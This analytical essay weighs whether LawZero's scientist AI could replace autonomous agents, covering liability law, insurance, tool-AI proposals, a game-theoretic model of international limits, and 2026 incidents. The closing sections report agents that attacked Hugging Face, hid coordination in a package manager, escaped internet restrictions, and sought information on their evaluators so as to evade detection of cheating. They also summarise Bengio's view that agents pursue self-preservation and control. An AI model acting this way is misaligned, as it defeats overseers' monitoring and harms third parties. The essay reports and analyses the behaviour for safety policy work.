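80,000 Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, reports the broader criticism that frontier capabilities are advancing so quickly, and cost so much to match, that a scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. A full-scale model funded by several governments might be as capable as any agent of its day and still be too late, because companies had already handed most of their work to agents.

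Be Giant gives 2027 as the year for LawZero to demonstrate its first working products. If that happens at the end of the year, a group of governments then takes a year to agree on funding, and training takes another year, the full-scale model would be ready at the end of 2029. At 14 to 15 points a year, the frontier would by then have risen 45 to 49 points above Astra. If training costs kept doubling every year, the $2 billion run in the earlier example would cost about $19 billion. The funders would have to pay for the frontier of 2029, so an estimate made in 2026 could be much too low.

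Bengio's response is partly that the plan should give an "anytime answer", with a rough version available soon and stronger guarantees in later versions. The rough version would be the guardrail, so the objection is weaker against it than against the full-scale model. The guardrail is the part of the plan most likely to arrive in time, but it probably won't reduce demand for agents.

His other answer is that the stakes justify trying even if success is unlikely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method preserves capability in small models, a 30% chance that somebody then pays for a full-scale model, a 40% chance that this model can compete with agents, and a 50% chance that it arrives while governments and companies can still change course. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of all four is 3%. Spending a few hundred million dollars on a 3% chance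 of preventing a global catastrophe could easily be worthwhile, but it would be a mistake to make plans that rely on the scientist AI displacing agents.

The timetable would be easier to meet if the frontier slowed down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. If all the leading developers paused for six months while a project 18 months behind continued, the gap would shrink from about 22 points to about 15. That would help LawZero compete more than most improvements to its own method would.

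## How rules, liability and incidents change the required level

How capable a scientist AI must be to replace demand for agents depends partly on the law. In an open market, it competes with every agent that developers sell, and users can ignore most of the damage those agents do to other people. If courts or insurers made someone pay for that damage, or if governments kept powerful agents off the market, a scientist AI could win customers without becoming more capable.

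### The same task under different rules

In the earlier $1,000 task, choosing the scientist AI costs the user $5 and five hours of her own work at $60 an hour. The agent succeeds 80% of the time, costs $20 and causes $300 of expected damage, of which she bears $30. Suppose that without any AI she would spend ten hours on the task and succeed 70% of the time. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other examples below.)

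| Setting | Value to her of the best alternative | Success rate the scientist AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open market | $750 | 105.5% |
| She is liable for all the damage | $480 | 78.5% |
| She must insure against it, at 1.3 times the expected damage | $390 | 69.5% |
| The law bans agents from the task | $100 | 40.5% |

A scientist AI that succeeds 85% of the time loses to an AI agent in the open market but beats it in the other three settings. Making the developer liable instead of the user changes little, because a developer who has to pay the strangers' $270 will probably add it to the price, which leaves the user with the same $480.

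A limit on powerful agents would be milder than the ban in the last row, because weaker agents would stay on sale. If those agents succeeded 45% of the time for $20 and did no damage, the scientist AI would need a success rate of 73.5%. The permitted agents couldn't improve past the limit, so while it held, the scientist AI would have to reach a fixed level rather than keep up with improving agents.

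A ban also depends on people accepting it. It costs this user $650 per task if she has to work unaided, $205 if she has the scientist AI that succeeds 85% of the time, and $455 if she has one that succeeds 60% of the time. So a scientist AI that no customer would choose over an agent could still make a ban easier to tolerate.

### Who pays under American law

At a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October, lawyers discussed how existing law might apply to an agent that acts on its own. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that a negligence claim needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said lawyers would pursue the company, not the model. But the panel thought liability would be harder to establish when several parties had modified an open model, or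 when nobody intended what the agent did.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, although experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents. Two proposals from October would extend the law. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In the example, third parties bear $270 of the $300, so this bill addresses most of the damage that users ignore.

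The other is the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know an agent could hack but failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

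That second condition could do more to help LawZero sell guardrails than to help a scientist AI replace agents, because a developer who installs a good guardrail may meet the standard and can then keep selling agents. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that deletes a customer's records by mistake.

Contracts are already shifting some of the cost of AI mistakes onto users. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. In principle, this should make those customers more careful about using agents, but only if they read the terms. The terms don't stop people who never agreed to them from suing the provider.

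Neither bill was law in early November. By then, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and were preparing further bills on testing and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Democrats take over in January, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto whatever they pass.

Even strict liability has little effect on the largest harms, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten-million chance per task of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10,000 per task, far more than the task is worth. But a company that would go bankrupt after paying $50 million has an expected loss of only $5 per task. Liability could therefore make users switch away from agents to avoid ordinary accidents, while hardly affecting their choice when the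 danger is loss of control.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could close that gap if insurers were able to pay. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models only up to $50 million, while specialist insurers put the largest AI companies' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer, said cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The October panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators must carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident in return for a cap on their liability. The cap would leave part of the gap open, since third parties or taxpayers would bear any damage above it.

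Insurers have been excluding AI from ordinary policies. They had doubts before this summer's best-known incident became public, an attack by agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reported on 15 July that conventional policies were not designed for agents, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack the next day.

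An exclusion should make agents less attractive to a company that knows about it. If the company's general policy used to cover losses caused by its agents, and the premium was the same with or without agents, the company could ignore even its own $30 of expected loss. Without the cover, it has to count that loss. But Erin Kenneally says most companies don't know they have lost their cover, in a podcast interview that Hinton (2026) summarises in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has an interest in saying so.

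Some insurance exclusions might also make a scientist AI less attractive. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes "absolute" AI exclusions in some policies for directors and professionals. An accountant with such a policy would presumably not be covered for bad advice from a scientist AI either. To favour the scientist AI, an insurer would have to distinguish systems that advise from systems that act.

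New insurance policies could increase demand for agents. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to cover small and medium-sized American businesses when their AI systems exceed their authority or act without required approval. A small firm that avoided agents because one bad action could ruin it might buy the policy and start using them. But insurers usually test a system before covering it, so they could charge more for dangerous agents. Whether that helps a scientist AI compete depends on whether premiums reflect harm to third parties or only to the policyholder.

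### Proposals to favour tools over autonomous systems

Some researchers want governments to hold back autonomous general systems and let other AI development continue. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, calls the rest "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he proposes national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. A developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, would have to show quantitatively that people could control it before anyone could deploy it.

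Tegmark counts self-driving cars as tool AI, so his category depends on whether people can control a system and doesn't exclude all agents. A scientist AI would qualify as tool AI only with good evidence that people could control it, and LawZero's planned agent might qualify on the same terms.

In *Keep the Future Human*, another physicist, Anthony Aguirre, instead draws the line at systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, which he thinks pose the worst risks. He proposes strict liability for these systems, which makes developers pay for harm even if nobody proves they were careless, and in some cases personal criminal liability for executives. Systems that lack one of the three properties could qualify for a "safe harbour" with ordinary fault-based liability. A scientist AI is general and intelligent but passive, so it could qualify, while an agent built around the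 same Predictor probably wouldn't. The scientist AI's customers would then pay less for liability than the agent's customers, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table.

Aguirre says liability is ultimately not the right way to prevent large-scale risks. He would start with it because legislators can clarify it quickly, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. He would also set hard limits on computing, with at most 10²⁷ operations in total going into any model's output and 10²⁰ operations a second when it runs.

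These limits would apply to a scientist AI too, but they could help a poorer developer catch up, which it might never do without them. If a training run at the limit costs $2 billion and chips get 30% cheaper every year, as Aguirre says they have, a project with $100 million could afford that run after about eight years.

### Whether countries would keep a limit

Bengio and colleagues compare the race for powerful AI to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union risked global destruction for a strategic advantage. They hope that a scientist AI would make global limits easier to agree on, but they don't say how many of the benefits of agents such an AI would have to provide.

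A simple game gives some idea. Two countries can each build powerful agents or keep to a limit. Agents are worth 100 to a country that builds them, and a scientist AI is worth *s* to a country that doesn't. If only one country builds agents, it gains a lead worth 20 and the other loses 20. Each country that builds them also imposes an expected loss of 30 on both, from accidents and loss of control. The payoffs to one country are:

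| | The other keeps the limit | The other builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the limit | *s* | *s* − 50 |
| It builds agents | 90 | 40 |

If *s* is 10, the countries would rather race, because each gets 40 if both build agents. If *s* is 60, both prefer a limit to a race, but each could get 90 by cheating. The limit would hold without enforcement only if *s* were above 90. In this example, Bengio and colleagues are right that a scientist AI can make a limit worth agreeing to, but maintaining the limit requires either a much better scientist AI or inspections.

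Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* before it gains anything, and the other country then builds agents too. Cheating is worth 90 × (1 − *d*) + 40 × *d*, so the limit holds if

*d* > (90 − *s*) / 50.

Inspectors must catch at least 60% of cheats at *s* = 60, but only 20% at *s* = 80. A better scientist AI therefore allows weaker inspection, even if it never matches what agents offer.

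Tegmark would object that a loss of 30 is too small. He calls the contest over AGI a suicide race, because the country that wins it loses control of the AI along with everyone else. Nextgov/FCW's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) quotes him saying that no government, including China's, has an incentive to build something that takes away its power. If each country that builds agents imposes a loss of 100 on both countries, cheating is worth only 20, and both will keep to the limit without inspections if the scientist AI is worth more than that.

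Governments would have to share Tegmark's view of the risk, though. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* suggests that much of the disagreement is about whether loss of control is worse or more likely than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule more may see a rival's lead as the greater danger. If the lead is worth 100 instead of 20, a scientist AI has to be worth more than 100 even with Tegmark's higher estimate of the risk, so it has to be better than agents. Companies reason in a similar way. In *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, Bengio told Goldman (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI.

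On verification, Aguirre points out that training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. Timing a chip's response to a signal could show roughly where it is, and chips could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. This seems promising for large training runs, but it wouldn't recall agents that people have already downloaded. Better methods would also weaken the limit. By one estimate that Aguirre cites, the computing needed to match a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a run at the limit three years from now would achieve as much as one about 16 times larger does today.

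Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

A scientist AI could make the limit harder to verify. A short program can turn the Predictor into an agent, so a country with a permitted frontier-level Predictor could break the limit very quickly. An inspector who counted chips would see nothing unusual. Civilian uranium enrichment creates a similar problem for nuclear inspectors. A weaker scientist AI would make cheating less rewarding, but it would also give people fewer reasons to accept the limit. Inspectors would probably need to see how countries used their Predictors as well as how they trained them.

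### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July, agents from an OpenAI training run attacked Hugging Face. According to Keith's report of the October panel, the agents had used a software package manager as a message board, gained internet access, and searched for information on how OpenAI was evaluating them, because it might detect their cheating. The panel heard that Hugging Face repelled the attack, but Dickinson Wright notes that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

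In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September, Bengio suggests that such behaviour comes from reinforcement learning and from imitating human text, as he did in his earlier work. A model trained this way behaves as if it were still seeking rewards, and he suggests predicting its behaviour by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. Such a system would try to stay in operation and gain control, because both help with almost any goal, and would cooperate with agents whose goals overlap with its own.

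The attack fits Bengio's explanation, which he presents as a set of hypotheses, but it also fits a simpler one, that OpenAI isolated and monitored its training environment badly. If Bengio is right, misconduct could become more severe as agents become more capable, which would raise *r* in the choice rule. The success rate required of a scientist AI would then fall each year wherever somebody had to pay for the damage. If poor isolation was the main cause, better security could reduce *r* without any change in how developers train agents.

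The attack gave ordinary customers only weak evidence about the product they were buying. The victim was another company, the agents were still in training, and OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a model that it used only internally. Making developers liable might therefore have prevented the attack, but making users liable would not have.

OpenAI responded by cutting its supply of new agents. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September, it paused further training and tool use by its most capable models after another agent evaded its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

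The delay reduced the supply of new agents, but it doesn't show that customers wanted fewer of them. When demand falls, sellers have unused capacity and tend to cut prices, whereas a fall in supply makes customers queue, pay more or use what is already on sale. OpenAI had started rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the delay mainly affected the agent customers would have bought next. If developers keep holding back new agents, the result would resemble strategic displacement, but no scientist AI would have caused it.

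### Whether buyers changed their behaviour

There is little sign in revenue that they did. Anthropic's revenue kept rising in the third quarter, when the attack became public. Its customers also had reason to worry about Anthropic itself, because Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company's own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Caution might explain some of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth that quarter, but so might stronger rivals or a nearly saturated market, and these effects can't be separated using total revenue alone.

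OpenAI's figures are less reliable. The Business Times reported annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. Such a rise in under seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two figures may measure different things. They are not evidence that customers left, but they are too uncertain to show how fast demand grew.

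Figures on companies' use of agents are also inconclusive. McKinsey reported in August that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Many respondents may have answered before the attack became public, so a survey from late autumn would be a better test.

Worried buyers also had no scientist AI to switch to. In autumn 2026 they could choose another developer's agent, supervise their agents more closely, use a chatbot or hire people. Continued spending on agents shows that the incidents didn't make those options attractive enough, but it is much weaker evidence of how many buyers would have chosen an honest adviser that could do most of the same work.

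The incidents may increase demand for guardrails more than demand for a non-agentic replacement. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI would resume the paused training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A developer in that position wants a monitor it can trust, and could be a customer for LawZero's first product.
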